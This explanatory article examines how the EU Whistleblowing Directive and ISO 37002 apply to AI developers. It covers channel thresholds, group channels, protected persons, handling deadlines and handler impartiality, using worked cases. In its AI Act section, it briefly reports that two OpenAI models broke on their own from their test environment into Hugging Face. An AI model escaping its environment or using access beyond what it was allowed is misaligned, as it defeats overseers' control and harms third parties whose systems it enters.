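# Internal reporting channels under the EU Whistleblowing Directive and ISO 37002, and how they apply to AI developers

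## What the directive and the ISO standard are

An internal reporting channel lets people who work for an organisation tell it, in confidence, that something there is wrong, and includes a procedure for looking into what they report. It can be as simple as a telephone line or a web form with a trained person behind it. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), private employers in the European Union with 50 or more workers must have one, whatever their line of business, and this includes companies that train AI models. ISO 37002, published in 2021, is a voluntary international guideline on how any organisation can run a channel well.

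### Why the EU legislated in 2019

In the preamble to the directive, the European Parliament and Council state that people who work for an organisation, or deal with it through their work, are often the first to know of a threat to the public interest. Fear of retaliation often keeps them quiet. If they do report, the authorities can investigate and prosecute breaches of EU law that might otherwise stay hidden. The lawmakers call such reports an "upstream component" of enforcement. The directive protects people who learn of a breach through work, but not bystanders, because a worker's livelihood depends on the party the report may anger.

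Under Article 1, the directive's purpose is to improve enforcement of EU law and policies in specific areas by setting common minimum standards for protecting whistleblowers. The preamble also justifies this protection because a person who reports a threat to the public interest is exercising the right to freedom of expression. But the enforcement purpose determined the directive's scope. The lawmakers wanted common standards in areas where enforcement needed strengthening, where under-reporting by insiders was a key part of the problem, and where breaches could seriously harm the public.

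The areas the directive covers include product safety, transport safety, the environment, nuclear safety, public health, consumer protection, and privacy and network security. It also covers the EU's own finances and the rules of the internal market, including competition law. Under the directive, a person can report a breach, meaning an act or omission that is unlawful under the rules in those areas or that defeats the object or purpose of those rules. A breach need not be a crime, and a report still counts even if national law treats the breach as an administrative matter.

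According to EPRS (2024), the European Parliament's research service, whistleblower protection before the directive was fragmented at national level, and EU rules covered only particular sectors, such as financial services and transport safety. An employee's protection therefore depended on the country and the sector. The directive's preamble treats this as a problem for the whole EU, because when one country protects whistleblowers poorly, breaches with cross-border effects damage EU policies in other countries too.

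The European Commission proposed the directive in April 2018. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, reached a deal in March 2019 and adopted the directive that October. It entered into force on 16 December 2019, according to the Commission's *Protection for whistleblowers*.

### How a directive reaches an employer

A directive is addressed to the member states, as Article 29 of this one confirms, and each state must pass its own laws to put it into effect, a step known as transposition. Article 8, on internal channels, therefore says that member states "shall ensure" that employers establish them. An engineer who reports a breach relies on national law, such as the German statute in Munich or the Irish one in Dublin. A company that lacks a required channel violates the national statute, while a country that has not passed a statute violates EU law, and the Commission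 can bring it before the Court of Justice of the European Union.

The directive also sets only minimum standards. Member states may treat reporting persons more favourably and may protect reports on matters outside the directive's list, but they may not use the directive to justify lowering existing protection. Two colleagues with the same concern who work for the same company in different countries may therefore have different rights. An employer's exact duties to its staff depend on national law as well as the directive.

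Governments had until 17 December 2021 to transpose the directive into national law, but they had until 17 December 2023 to require private firms with 50 to 249 workers to set up an internal channel. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), a note on the final compromise, presents the extra time as a way to ease the burden on small and medium-sized firms.

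Only three member states had adopted and notified complete laws by the first deadline, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)269* (2024). Eight more did so in 2022 and thirteen in 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against 24 states in January 2022 and took six of them to the Court in March 2023. The Court has since fined five states a total of more than €38 million for the delay, according to the EU Whistleblowing Monitor, a website that tracks the national laws. The fines fell on governments rather than on companies without channels because a directive binds member states.

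According to the EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026), all 27 member states had laws implementing the directive as of April 2026, but none of those laws fully complied with it. The Monitor also reports that the Commission is evaluating the directive.

### Three routes for a report

A person who has learned of a breach through work can raise it in three ways. Internal reporting means telling the organisation itself. External reporting means telling a competent authority, a national body that the government has designated to receive such reports. Public disclosure means making the information public, including through newspapers and social media. The directive's preamble also mentions disclosure to elected officials, trade unions and civil society organisations.

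Negotiators were still discussing how to rank these routes near the end of the talks. On 6 March 2019, five days before the final round, the member states' ambassadors in Brussels gave their negotiators more flexibility on this point, according to the note from the Council of the European Union. The main argument for sending people to their employer first was speed, because the employer is closest to the problem and often has the power to fix it. The Council also wanted to spare organisations unjustified damage to their reputation, and the directive's preamble cites empirical studies in which most whistleblowers turned to their own organisation anyway. But the employer may have the most to lose from a report, and it controls the career of the person who makes it.

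The directive encourages internal reporting without making it compulsory. Article 7 requires member states to encourage people to use the internal channel first where the organisation can deal with the breach effectively and the reporting person believes there is no risk of retaliation. Article 10 allows people to go straight to a competent authority instead, without losing protection.

The European Commission found in 2024 that several member states wrongly required people to report internally first, or allowed direct external reports only in specific circumstances. In those countries, whether an employee reports internally before going outside could matter a good deal, despite the directive.

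The directive sets stricter conditions for protecting people who disclose a breach publicly. In outline, it protects a person who goes public after an external report did not lead to appropriate action in time. It also protects someone who goes public without first reporting externally, if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that an external report would lead to retaliation or have little chance of success.

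### ISO 37002

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a worldwide federation of national standards bodies, published *Whistleblowing management systems* in 2021. Usually cited as ISO 37002, it is a guideline for setting up, running and improving a system for handling reports. It is based on the principles of trust, impartiality and protection, and suits organisations of any size, public or private, in any country. Its aims include encouraging reports, supporting the people who make them and dealing with reports properly and on time, according to *International whistleblowing management system published* (2021), an announcement from BSI, the British standards body that led the work. Organisations may choose to use the guideline to help meet their legal duties, but it creates no legal duties and gives employees no rights in court. It also has a wider scope than the directive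 because it covers "wrongdoing", which includes acts and omissions that can cause harm, whether or not they break a law. ISO confirmed the 2021 edition on 30 July 2026, so it remains current.

### The AI Act, the AI Office and the Code of Practice

Neither the directive nor ISO 37002 is about AI. The EU's AI law is the AI Act, which the European Commission's page *AI Act* calls the first-ever legal framework on AI. It is a regulation, which means it binds companies directly, without national legislation, and its Article 87 links it to the directive. The central rules for developers of large models concern general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and serve as the basis for many products. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) summarises these rules. Every provider of such a model must document certain information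 about it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk, the most advanced class, must also address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, offensive cyber operations and loss of control.

The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces these rules on general-purpose models. The rules have applied since 2 August 2025, but enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Office also runs a tool for people who work with AI providers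 to report possible violations of the Act.

The Office can make little use of such powers if it does not know that something has happened. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had, on their own, broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. An employee's report is one of the few other ways such news could get out.

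The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act. A provider that does not sign it must still comply with the Act and show compliance in another way. The EU has a separate code on marking and labelling AI-generated content, whose first list of signatories had more than 180 organisations in August 2026.

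Suppose a researcher at an AI developer believes that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and that the company is about to release it after too little testing. An organisation that follows ISO 37002 would accept this as a report, because the possible harm is enough. But the guideline cannot protect the researcher from being fired. The directive can, through national law, but it was written for breaches of EU law, and the researcher may be unable to name a rule the company has broken, or there may not be one. It is therefore unclear whether someone can safely use these channels to report a danger that isn't a crime.

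## Which AI developers must have a channel, and who may use it

Whether a researcher worried about a new model has an internal reporting channel depends first on which company employs them. Article 8 of the Directive requires each "legal entity" with 50 or more workers to have one. The European Commission's *Minutes of the sixth meeting of the Commission expert group* (2021), which record talks with national officials on transposition, explain that the term means an entity with its own legal personality. This excludes corporate groups, research teams and branch offices. A developer with thousands of staff around the world may therefore have to run a channel in one EU country but not in another.

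### The threshold and its exceptions

The threshold depends only on the number of workers, not on revenue, computing power or the danger of the product. When national officials asked how to count staff, the Commission referred them to its 2003 recommendation defining small and medium-sized enterprises. The minutes link that advice to the paragraph on public bodies, but that paragraph also uses a threshold of 50 workers.

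Headcount is a worse guide to risk in AI than in most industries, because a start-up of 40 people can rent the computing power it needs and release a model worldwide. Article 8 exempts some firms from the 50-worker threshold, so they must have a channel whatever their size. These are firms covered by the EU acts listed in two parts of the directive's annex. One part covers financial services, including banking, insurance, investment funds, payment services and, since later amendments, crowdfunding and crypto-assets. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council describe the exempt firms more narrowly, as those that the listed acts already require to have internal channels. An AI company of a dozen people could need a channel if it is itself a regulated payment firm, but probably not if it only sells fraud-detection software to a bank.

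Article 8(7) is a more promising way to cover small AI developers. It lets a member state require private firms with fewer than 50 workers to set up channels, after assessing the firms' activities and the resulting risk "for, in particular, the environment and public health". The member state must send the Commission its reasons and the criteria it used, and the Commission passes the decision on to the other member states. The public health wording easily covers a model that could help someone design a pathogen. It fits a model that could help someone break into computer networks less well, but the words "in particular" allow other kinds of risk to count. A government worried about small AI developers could probably use Article 8(7) without waiting for new EU legislation.

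Every legal entity in the public sector needs a channel, including any company that a public body owns or controls, but member states may exempt entities with fewer than 50 workers. A state-owned AI laboratory with 30 workers therefore needs a channel unless its member state has exempted it.

Staff of a private firm below the threshold can still report to a competent authority, and the firm may set up a channel voluntarily. The preamble allows governments to encourage voluntary channels with lighter requirements, as long as the firm keeps reports confidential and follows them up diligently.

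### Sharing a channel and hiring someone to run it

Private firms with 50 to 249 workers may share resources for receiving and investigating reports, even if the firms are unrelated. For example, two AI start-ups of 80 people each could jointly pay for one investigator. Each firm must still protect confidentiality, give feedback and address the reported breach. Firms with 250 or more workers cannot use this option.

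However, a firm of any size may hire a third party to run its channel. The preamble suggests platform providers, outside lawyers, auditors, and trade union or employee representatives. In November 2021, the Commission told national officials that the third party may receive reports and, if it is an auditor or law firm, perhaps investigate them too, but that the company must deal with any breach. It added that the third party must not be affiliated with the company, which rules out its parent and every other company in the group.

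### One channel for a group, or one for each company

That last condition matters a great deal to multinationals, which commonly prefer reports to go to a central compliance team, according to ACC Docket's *Staying Compliant with the EU Whistleblower Law*. The law firm Freshfields' 2021 account, *Whistleblowing in the EU*, says the dispute over group channels began in Sweden, whose draft law would have required a channel in every company with 50 or more workers, even inside a group. Estonia read the directive the same way. In June 2021, a number of companies wrote jointly to Brussels, asking for an interpretation that would let them run one central system and keep their investigators at group level.

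The European Commission (2021) refused about two weeks later. It wrote that Article 8(3) "leaves no room for interpretation" and that each legal entity with 50 or more workers needs its own channel, even if it belongs to a group. A group may also run a central channel and encourage staff to use it, but the person reporting chooses between the two.

The companies had argued that a whistleblower in a small subsidiary is easy to identify, and that the subsidiary's own managers may be involved in the wrongdoing. The Commission answered that every channel must keep the whistleblower's identity confidential, and that someone who distrusts local management can turn to the parent company or to an authority. It answered the complaint about cost by saying that the directive already took the burden into account. The companies also pointed out that European groups commonly centralise their systems. But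 a study done for the Commission before it proposed the directive found that potential whistleblowers often did not know where or how to report, partly because they had no trusted person nearby. The law firm Morrison Foerster disputed this in *The European Commission Expert Group’s Requirement for Local Hotlines*, arguing that central hotlines are just as accessible as local ones.

A duty of confidentiality does little to protect an engineer in a company of 60 if only three people there could have known the fact reported. The text of the Directive still favours the Commission's reading, though. Article 8(6) lets only firms with up to 249 workers pool their resources, and that limit would have little purpose if every large group could pool them anyway. Recital 55 refers to a company receiving reports from workers of its subsidiaries, but it is compatible with both readings because it does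 not say that the subsidiaries may then do without their own channels.

The Commission made two concessions. First, a subsidiary with 50 to 249 workers may use its parent's investigators if it keeps its own channel, tells staff that people at headquarters may see a report, and lets the reporting person object. The subsidiary must still give feedback and take any other follow-up measures itself. Second, if a report to a subsidiary of any size reveals a problem that the subsidiary has no power to fix, the person handling the report may ask the reporting person's permission to pass the matter to the group company that can fix it. A reporting person who refuses can withdraw the report and go to an authority.

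At an AI developer, the second concession could cover most of the serious cases. A subsidiary set up in Dublin for sales and legal work probably couldn't delay the release of a model trained in San Francisco, so its handler would often have to ask to send the report there. The companies' case for central handling is therefore stronger in AI than in, say, a chain of factories with separate managers. The local channel still has some value for the person reporting, because the subsidiary has legal duties towards them that an American parent may not have.

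The European Commission's *Implementation and application of Directive 2019/1937* (2024) found that a few member states, which it did not name, wrongly allow groups to set up channels solely at group level. The Commission thinks this defeats the aim of keeping channels accessible and close to the people who might use them. German law has much the same result. It lets a parent, sister or subsidiary company serve as the "third party" that runs a channel for several companies in the group, as *Datenschutzkonforme Ausgestaltung von Hinweisgebersystemen in Konzernkonstellationen*, a German paper on data protection in whistleblowing systems, explains. The advisory firm Ebner Stolz (2024) adds that staff must be able to report in the main working language of their own subsidiary.

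National whistleblowing authorities also disagree about group channels. Their European network, NEIWA (2026), sent the Commission anonymised comments from its members. One comment proposes an explicit exception for business groups. Another would let companies with fewer than 250 workers use the group's channel, and a third would have the directive state that a group channel may supplement a local one but never replace it. The network also reports that the rules on sharing do not cover companies in different member states in enough detail.

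Only the Court of Justice can settle the question, as the Commission acknowledged in its 2021 letter. By April 2026 the Commission had taken no enforcement action over the substance of any national law, according to the EU Whistleblowing Monitor. The Commission was still evaluating the directive in late November, when national experts met in Brussels to discuss the preliminary findings of a supporting study, according to *V Bruslju o izvajanju evropske direktive o zaščiti prijaviteljev* by Slovenia's anti-corruption authority (Komisija za preprečevanje korupcije). For now, a German subsidiary that relies on its group's channel as German law allows is complying with the law that binds it.

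### Who may use the channel, and who is protected

The directive protects more people than companies must allow to use their channels. Under Article 8(2), a company must open its channel to its workers. It may also open it to self-employed people, shareholders, managers and board members, volunteers, trainees, former staff, and people who work for its contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. Article 4 protects all of these people, as well as job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment. Article 8(2) does not mention applicants, but the preamble urges companies to accept reports, as far as possible, from anyone who learns something through work with the corporate group. A contractor without access to the channel can report to a competent authority instead.

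The Directive takes its broad definition of "worker" from EU law on free movement. A worker is someone who, for a certain time, performs services for another person, under that person's direction, in return for pay. Part-time, fixed-term and agency staff qualify, as do people who are not EU citizens, which matters because AI developers recruit worldwide. The Directive also protects people who help someone report, colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation at work, and organisations that the reporting person owns or works for.

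Outside evaluators, who test a developer's models for dangerous abilities, fit this scheme fairly well when they work under contract. A consultant working alone counts as self-employed, and an employee of a testing firm counts as working under the direction of a contractor. Both can report breaches at the developer, because Article 5 includes breaches in another organisation with which the person is in contact through work. The developer could retaliate by ending the contract or refusing to work with the testing firm again, and the preamble lists cancelled contracts and blacklisting as examples of retaliation. Only a natural person can be a reporting person, but the testing firm can also be protected against such treatment.

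It is less clear whether the directive covers an academic who finds a fault while using a public chatbot. The academic learned of the fault through work, but the directive also requires that the person could suffer retaliation in that work. A researcher who depends on special access from the developer could lose that access. One with an ordinary subscription looks more like the "citizen bystanders" whom the lawmakers left out.

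Data workers, who label training material or rate a model's answers, often work for a subcontractor or as freelancers. Article 4 covers both groups. A labelling company in the EU with 50 or more workers must have its own channel, but that channel may be of little use to a worker whose concern is about the developer that is the company's client. The developer decides whether to open its own channel to that worker.

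National laws do not always keep to these lists. The European Commission found that several member states had left out some of the groups, such as trainees, volunteers, contractors or suppliers. Most had also dropped the references to the EU treaties in their definitions of workers and self-employed people, so national definitions apply instead. Three members of NEIWA commented on who is covered, and the problems raised included the uncertain meaning of "shareholders" and "volunteers". Germany's *Gesetz für einen besseren Schutz hinweisgebender Personen* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2023) uses a general formula, protecting natural persons who obtained information in connection with their professional activity or in the run-up to it. French law goes beyond the directive, which protects only natural persons as helpers of a whistleblower, by also protecting organisations that help, such as trade unions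 and civil society groups, according to the *Evaluation of the Whistleblower Protection Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2026) by the EESC, the EU's advisory body of employers, unions and civil society.

### Staff in California and London

No article of the directive defines its geographic scope, but a subsidiary incorporated in Ireland is bound by Irish law even if a Californian company owns all its shares. Its workers, whatever their nationality, can report a breach by the parent company if their work brings them into contact with it.

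The position of a researcher whom the parent employs in San Francisco is much less certain. Suppose the company sells its model in the EU and the researcher discovers that it is breaking an EU rule. On the Directive's wording alone, the researcher might qualify for protection, because Article 4 does not require a reporting person to live or work in the EU, and Article 6(4) protects a person who reports to an EU body on the same conditions as one who reports to a national authority. But protection comes through national law, and it is doubtful that any of the 27 national laws governs an American company's dismissal of an employee in San Francisco. The researcher could therefore lose their job without a remedy under EU law, even if a European authority made good use of the report.

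Even within the EU, NEIWA's members see an unsolved problem with legal remedies for retaliation in a member state other than the one where the whistleblower lives. They suggest that member states recognise each other's decisions on who counts as a whistleblower.

Staff in London are no better placed than staff in San Francisco. The United Kingdom left the EU before the deadline for implementing the directive, so it never had to do so, and staff there rely on British whistleblowing law. The same doubt applies to a data worker in Nairobi whose employer labels images for a European developer. Someone employed by an Irish company but working temporarily in London or California has a better argument, since Irish law binds the employer, but a court might still have to decide which country's employment law applies.

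It is also unclear whether an American developer without an EU subsidiary might have to set up a channel. The preamble connects the duty to a firm's "obligation to collect VAT", and a foreign company that sells subscriptions to European consumers may have to collect that tax. But the preamble cannot create a duty that the articles do not contain, so this phrase is weak support for one. Article 8 does not specify whether an EU company's staff outside the EU count towards the 50-worker threshold.

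### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a US developer has an Irish subsidiary with 300 workers, a German one with 60 and a French one with 20, while an independent European start-up has 40 workers. None of the companies here is a financial firm, and no government here has used its power to require smaller companies to have a channel.

| Company | Workers | Must it have its own channel? | Options |
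|---|---|---|---|
| Irish subsidiary | 300 | Yes | It may hire an unaffiliated third party, but is too large to share resources |
| German subsidiary | 60 | Yes | It may share resources with other firms of 50 to 249 workers; German law also lets another group company run the channel |
| French subsidiary | 20 | No | Its staff may use a group channel that is open to them, or go to an authority |
| Independent start-up | 40 | No | It may set up a channel voluntarily; its staff may go to an authority |

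The three subsidiaries have 380 workers in total, but each company's workers are counted separately. On the Commission's reading, the Irish and German companies cannot pool resources because the Irish one has more than 249 workers. The German company could still use the American parent's investigators on the conditions described above. Under German law, it could also have its Irish sister company run the channel, although the Commission would object.

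Suppose an employee in each company learns that the developer has hidden a safety test result in breach of EU law. The Irish and German employees can report to a handler in their own company, who may need to ask permission to send the matter to the United States. The French employee has no local handler. If the group's central channel accepts the report, the employee can reasonably expect protection, because the Commission told national officials that a subsidiary's worker who uses a parent's central channel is protected. The Commission did not discuss parents outside the EU, so reporting to a competent authority is safer.

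An employee of the start-up who finds the same thing may have nobody inside the company to tell except the founders. The start-up would have to set up a channel if it hired ten more people. Because each company's staff are counted separately, a group that divided 200 staff among five companies of 40 would not need any channel. This rule gives staff of large subsidiaries a channel nearby, but it can leave staff of small ones with none.

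Mistral AI is a French company based in Paris with several hundred staff, so it needs a channel however the dispute over groups ends. OpenAI and Anthropic are American and serve European customers through OpenAI Ireland Limited and Anthropic Ireland Limited. Whether each Irish company needs a channel depends on how many people it employs itself, not on the size of the group. Google DeepMind is based in London and belongs to Google, whose main EU company, Google Ireland Limited, is far above the threshold. That does not give a DeepMind researcher in London a right to use the Irish channel. A colleague in Paris would need to check which Google company is named in their employment contract.

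## How a report is received, handled and answered

Article 9 of the directive sets out what a company must do with a report made through its internal channel. Suppose a researcher works for an independent AI developer in Dublin that has 300 staff and plans to release a new model on 19 October 2026. The researcher finds that colleagues have left a failed safety test out of the documents they are preparing for the AI Office. Assume for now that the omission breaches EU law. The researcher reports it on Monday 7 September.

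### Making the report

Article 9(2) lets the company accept reports in writing, orally or both, so it can offer a web form without a telephone line, or the reverse. The Directive's preamble gives post, complaint boxes and online platforms as examples of channels for written reports, and hotlines and other voice messaging systems for oral ones. The company must run whichever channel it chooses securely and keep the researcher's identity confidential.

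The researcher can also ask to report at a face-to-face meeting, which the company must arrange "within a reasonable timeframe". Article 9(2) mentions meetings in its sentence on oral reporting, so a company that accepts only written reports might argue that it does not have to offer them. Recital 53 weakens that argument because it extends the option to reporting channels in general. Neither text sets a number of days. A meeting is worth requesting when the evidence is technical, because the researcher can explain the test logs to a handler, such as a lawyer, who might not understand them from a web form.

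The researcher can report without proof and before the company has sent the incomplete documents. Under Article 5, "information on breaches" includes reasonable suspicions, attempts to conceal a breach, and breaches that have not happened yet but are very likely to.

A researcher may well raise a problem first with a team lead or in a chat thread. This counts as internal reporting under Article 5, which defines it as the oral or written communication of information on breaches within a legal entity. But the procedures in Article 9 are for the reporting channel, and a team lead who has never heard of the directive is unlikely to treat a chat message as a report that must be answered by a deadline. A researcher who wants an answer by a deadline is better off using the channel.

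### Acknowledgment, follow-up and feedback

The company has seven days to acknowledge the report. The acknowledgment only has to confirm receipt, but the period for feedback runs from its date.

The company must also designate an "impartial person or department" to follow up on reports. This handler may be the same person who receives them. The handler stays in contact with the researcher, asks for more information where necessary and gives feedback. According to the preamble, the researcher does not have to provide the extra information.

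How much the company has to do depends on two definitions in Article 5 of the Directive. The first is follow-up, which means any action that the recipient of a report, or a competent authority, takes to assess the accuracy of the allegations and, "where relevant, to address the breach reported". The article's examples are an internal enquiry, an investigation, a prosecution, an action to recover funds and the closure of the procedure. A company cannot prosecute anyone, but the preamble adds examples that suit employers better, such as referring the matter to a competent authority, redirecting a complaint that affects only the reporting person's own rights, or closing a case for lack of evidence.

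Feedback means telling the reporting person what action the company has "envisaged or taken" in response to the report, and why. A plan is enough, because the action need only be "envisaged". A letter telling the researcher that the company has opened an investigation because the logs support the allegation would be feedback. So would a letter explaining that the company has closed the case because the test was a trial run that nobody had to document. A letter that only thanks the researcher and says the company takes safety seriously would not be feedback, because it gives neither an action nor a reason. The preamble allows the company to withhold information that would prejudice the enquiry or affect the rights of the person accused.

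Article 9 requires "diligent" follow-up but does not define the word. The preamble gives some guidance through examples of channels that did not work properly. In one, the company did not deal with the report diligently or within a reasonable time. In another, it took no appropriate action even though its own enquiry had confirmed a breach. Diligence is a standard for the handler's effort, not the result, so a handler who files the researcher's report and waits for the deadline would clearly fall short, while one who interviews two people, misreads a log and wrongly closes the case might still meet the standard.

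Finally, the company must provide clear and easily accessible information on how to report to competent authorities and, "where relevant", to EU bodies. The AI Office is relevant for a developer of general-purpose models, so the company's notice should include the Office's reporting tool. The preamble suggests putting the information on the company's website, in a visible place and in ethics training, where contractors and suppliers can also find it. In an urgent case, this modest duty may be the most useful one in the article, because the researcher can report externally at once.

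### What the researcher cannot demand

Article 9 sets a deadline for giving feedback but not for reaching a finding. According to the preamble, a company that is still deciding how to follow up after three months need only tell the researcher so and explain what further feedback to expect. This flexibility is reasonable, because an investigation of a large model could easily take longer than three months, especially if the handler has to rerun tests. It also means a company can meet the deadline without deciding whether the allegation is true.

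It is less clear whether the company must ever tell the researcher how the case ended. Article 11 requires competent authorities to communicate the final outcome of their investigations, but Article 9 has no equivalent for employers. Under recital 57, the reporting person should learn of an investigation's progress and outcome "in all cases". A recital cannot create a duty by itself, but a court could use this one to interpret the handler's duty to "maintain communication". On that reading, a handler who announced an investigation in December and then never wrote again would be in breach. The company could respond that lawmakers would have written an explicit duty for employers if they had wanted one, as they did for authorities.

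The directive is also inconsistent about whether a company must remedy a breach. Article 9 does not list a separate duty to do so. But Article 8(6), which lets medium-sized firms share resources, preserves the obligation that the directive imposes on them "to address the reported breach". Together with the definition of follow-up, this makes a fairly strong case that a company must act on a breach it confirms. The directive sets no deadline for this, though, and the obligation covers only breaches. If the handler found that the Dublin company had documented everything correctly but the model was still dangerous, Article 9 would not require the company to reduce the danger.

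The company may continue to train, sell or release a product while the handler investigates a report about it. Article 9 gives the handler no power to stop a release and no explicit right to see documents or question staff, although diligent follow-up would seem to require both. Article 11 requires authorities to have "adequate resources", but the directive sets no such requirement for an employer's handler, who may need an engineer's help and a lot of computing power to check a claim about a model.

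### Six weeks to a release

The company in Dublin must acknowledge the report of 7 September by 14 September. If it does so on 9 September, feedback is due by 9 December. If it never acknowledges the report, the three months allowed by Article 9 start at the end of the seven-day period, and feedback is due by 14 December. The release on 19 October falls before either feedback deadline.

| Company acknowledges the report | Feedback due by | Days after the release |
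|---|---|---|
| On 9 September | 9 December | 51 |
| On 14 September, the last permitted day | 14 December | 56 |
| Never | 14 December | 56 |
| Late, on 30 September | 14 or 30 December, depending on the reading | 56 or 72 |

The last row shows a small gap in Article 9. The deadline runs from the acknowledgment or, if the company sent none, from the end of the seven days. Read literally, an acknowledgment sent on 30 September would move the deadline to 30 December, so the company would gain 16 days by being late. The article does not settle the point, but it would make more sense to treat a late acknowledgment as if the company had sent none, because the rule for missing acknowledgments evidently exists to stop companies from gaining time by not sending one.

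The researcher can argue for an earlier answer because the requirement is "a reasonable timeframe", and three months is only the maximum. An answer after 13 weeks hardly looks reasonable when the company knows that it will release the model in six. Recital 67, in a passage mainly about authorities, supports this by linking the time for follow-up and feedback to the need to address the problem promptly. The company could respond that a reasonable time depends on how long a careful investigation takes, and that a launch date does not shorten it. The researcher's reading seems better for follow-up, since a diligent handler would surely look first at whatever is about to become irreversible. But even if a court agreed, the researcher would be entitled only to earlier feedback, and the company could reply on 16 October that it was investigating and release the model the following Monday.

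Recital 62 of the Directive lists situations in which an authority is better placed to act than the employer. One is a breach that requires urgent action, for instance to protect people's health and safety, so the researcher does not have to wait for the company. The AI Office can restrict a model's access to the market, which no internal handler can do. A researcher who reports internally on 7 September and hears nothing useful by the end of the month would have good reason to go to the Office while there is still time.

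Companies have to act much faster when they must report to a regulator. Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial website, reproduces the final text of the Code, which sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office. Except in exceptional circumstances, a signatory must send an initial report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model, and ten days for a death.

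These deadlines do not apply to the missing test, which is not an incident, but they could apply to another employee's report that, for example, a model had broken into another company's systems. The deadlines run from when the signatory becomes "aware" of its model's involvement. The Code does not specify whose awareness counts, and a reasonably likely suspicion is enough. If a handler had known for a month, the company would find it hard to claim that it had not known. A developer that has signed the Code therefore has its own reasons to make handlers read reports on the day they arrive and pass on the facts, though not the reporter's name.

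### What "impartial" requires

The directive does not define "impartial". The closest thing to a definition is in recital 56, which lets the company choose a handler to suit its structure, but the function should ensure "independence and absence of conflict of interest". These are separate conditions. Independence depends on who can give the handler orders or dismiss them. A handler has a conflict of interest if they stand to gain or lose from the answer. An outside lawyer with no stake in a model may still lack independence because they rely on the chief executive for next year's contract. A senior auditor whom the chief executive cannot dismiss may have a conflict of interest because they approved the documents in question.

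The recital adds that in smaller entities the handler can also have another job. Its examples include the heads of compliance, human resources, finance and audit, legal, privacy or integrity officers, and board members. It does not define "smaller". It implies that a larger company should use people whose main work is handling reports, but no article requires this.

The list shows that the lawmakers did not intend a very strict test, since it includes chief financial officers, who have an obvious interest in the company's success. This matters at AI developers, where many employees hold shares or options that could rise in value after a successful release. If any financial interest in the company disqualified a handler, almost nobody inside could handle reports. A disqualifying conflict must therefore be more closely tied to the report, such as having made the decision in question, having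 supervised the person accused, or having a bonus that depends on the release.

The company designates its handler before it knows what anyone will report, so someone who is generally impartial may have a conflict of interest in a particular case. The directive has no rule on when a handler must step aside and does not require a substitute. But Article 9 requires an impartial handler, with no exceptions, and a company that names only one person cannot provide one when the report is about that person. Naming a second handler in advance, and letting the reporting person choose between them, would solve most of this problem with little extra work.

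A general counsel, the company's most senior lawyer, fits the recital's list and would be acceptable as the handler of many reports in a modestly sized company. General counsel know how to conduct an enquiry, keep a secret and preserve evidence. But their job is to protect the company, and when an allegation could lead to a fine, the company may benefit from a finding that nothing happened. In the Dublin case, the general counsel may also have reviewed the documents for the AI Office. If so, they would be investigating their own work, and the company should choose someone else.

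Unlike a lawyer, the head of safety would understand the failed test at once and could probably tell in an afternoon whether it mattered. Recital 56 does not mention this role, but its list is only illustrative. However, most of the safety problems that a researcher at an AI developer would want to report involve the safety team's work or a decision in which its head took part. A head of safety who argued against the release and lost also has a conflict of interest, but one that favours the report. It would usually be better for the head of safety to advise the handler on technical questions, as long as the report does not concern the safety team and the handler can keep the source confidential.

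### Reports about the chief executive or a launch

The officers named in recital 56 are supposed to be "well placed to report directly to the organisational head". This helps with an ordinary report, because the handler can quickly reach somebody with the power to act. It works badly when the report is about the chief executive, because the handler would be investigating the person who sets their pay and would have nobody above that person to tell.

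A launch decision raises nearly the same problem, even without personal misconduct. Suppose the researcher in Dublin learns that the chief executive, the head of product and the general counsel all knew about the failed test and agreed to go ahead. Every senior manager who could act on the report has then already approved the launch. The company may also have announced the launch date, which makes it harder to conclude that the researcher is right.

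A board committee would be a better choice here, provided that its members do not manage the company, because they can dismiss the chief executive, who cannot dismiss them. Recital 56 allows a single board member to handle reports in a smaller entity, and although Article 9 refers to a "person or department", it would be odd to allow one director but not three. A company worried about the wording can designate the committee's chair. A committee that meets every two months cannot acknowledge reports within seven days or keep up a conversation with a researcher, so it needs a secretary or investigator who answers to it and not to management. The committee is also no longer impartial if the full board approved the launch based on the incomplete documents, since its members might prefer not to discover what they had missed.

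Some AI developers also have a body outside the ordinary board, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect members of the company's board. Such a trust has strong independence if management can neither remove its members nor cut off their funds. It would presumably count as a third party, which Article 8(5) allows to run the channel for the company, but the Commission's objection to affiliated third parties could rule out a trust that chooses directors. It might also lack the staff to investigate reports. It would be safer for the company to keep an ordinary handler, who would send reports about the chief executive or the board to the trust if the reporting person agrees.

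An outside ombudsperson, an independent person paid by the company to receive and look into complaints, comes closest to what the directive describes for third parties. Under the preamble, third parties should guarantee independence, confidentiality, data protection and secrecy, and Article 8(5) applies the safeguards of Article 9(1) to them too. An ombudsperson has no career in the company and no part in the launch. But if the chief executive can end the contract at a month's notice, the ombudsperson is hardly more independent than an employee, and a law firm acting as ombudsperson has a clear conflict of interest if it also defends the company in court. A fixed term that only the board can end early would deal with the first problem, and appointing a different firm would deal with the second.

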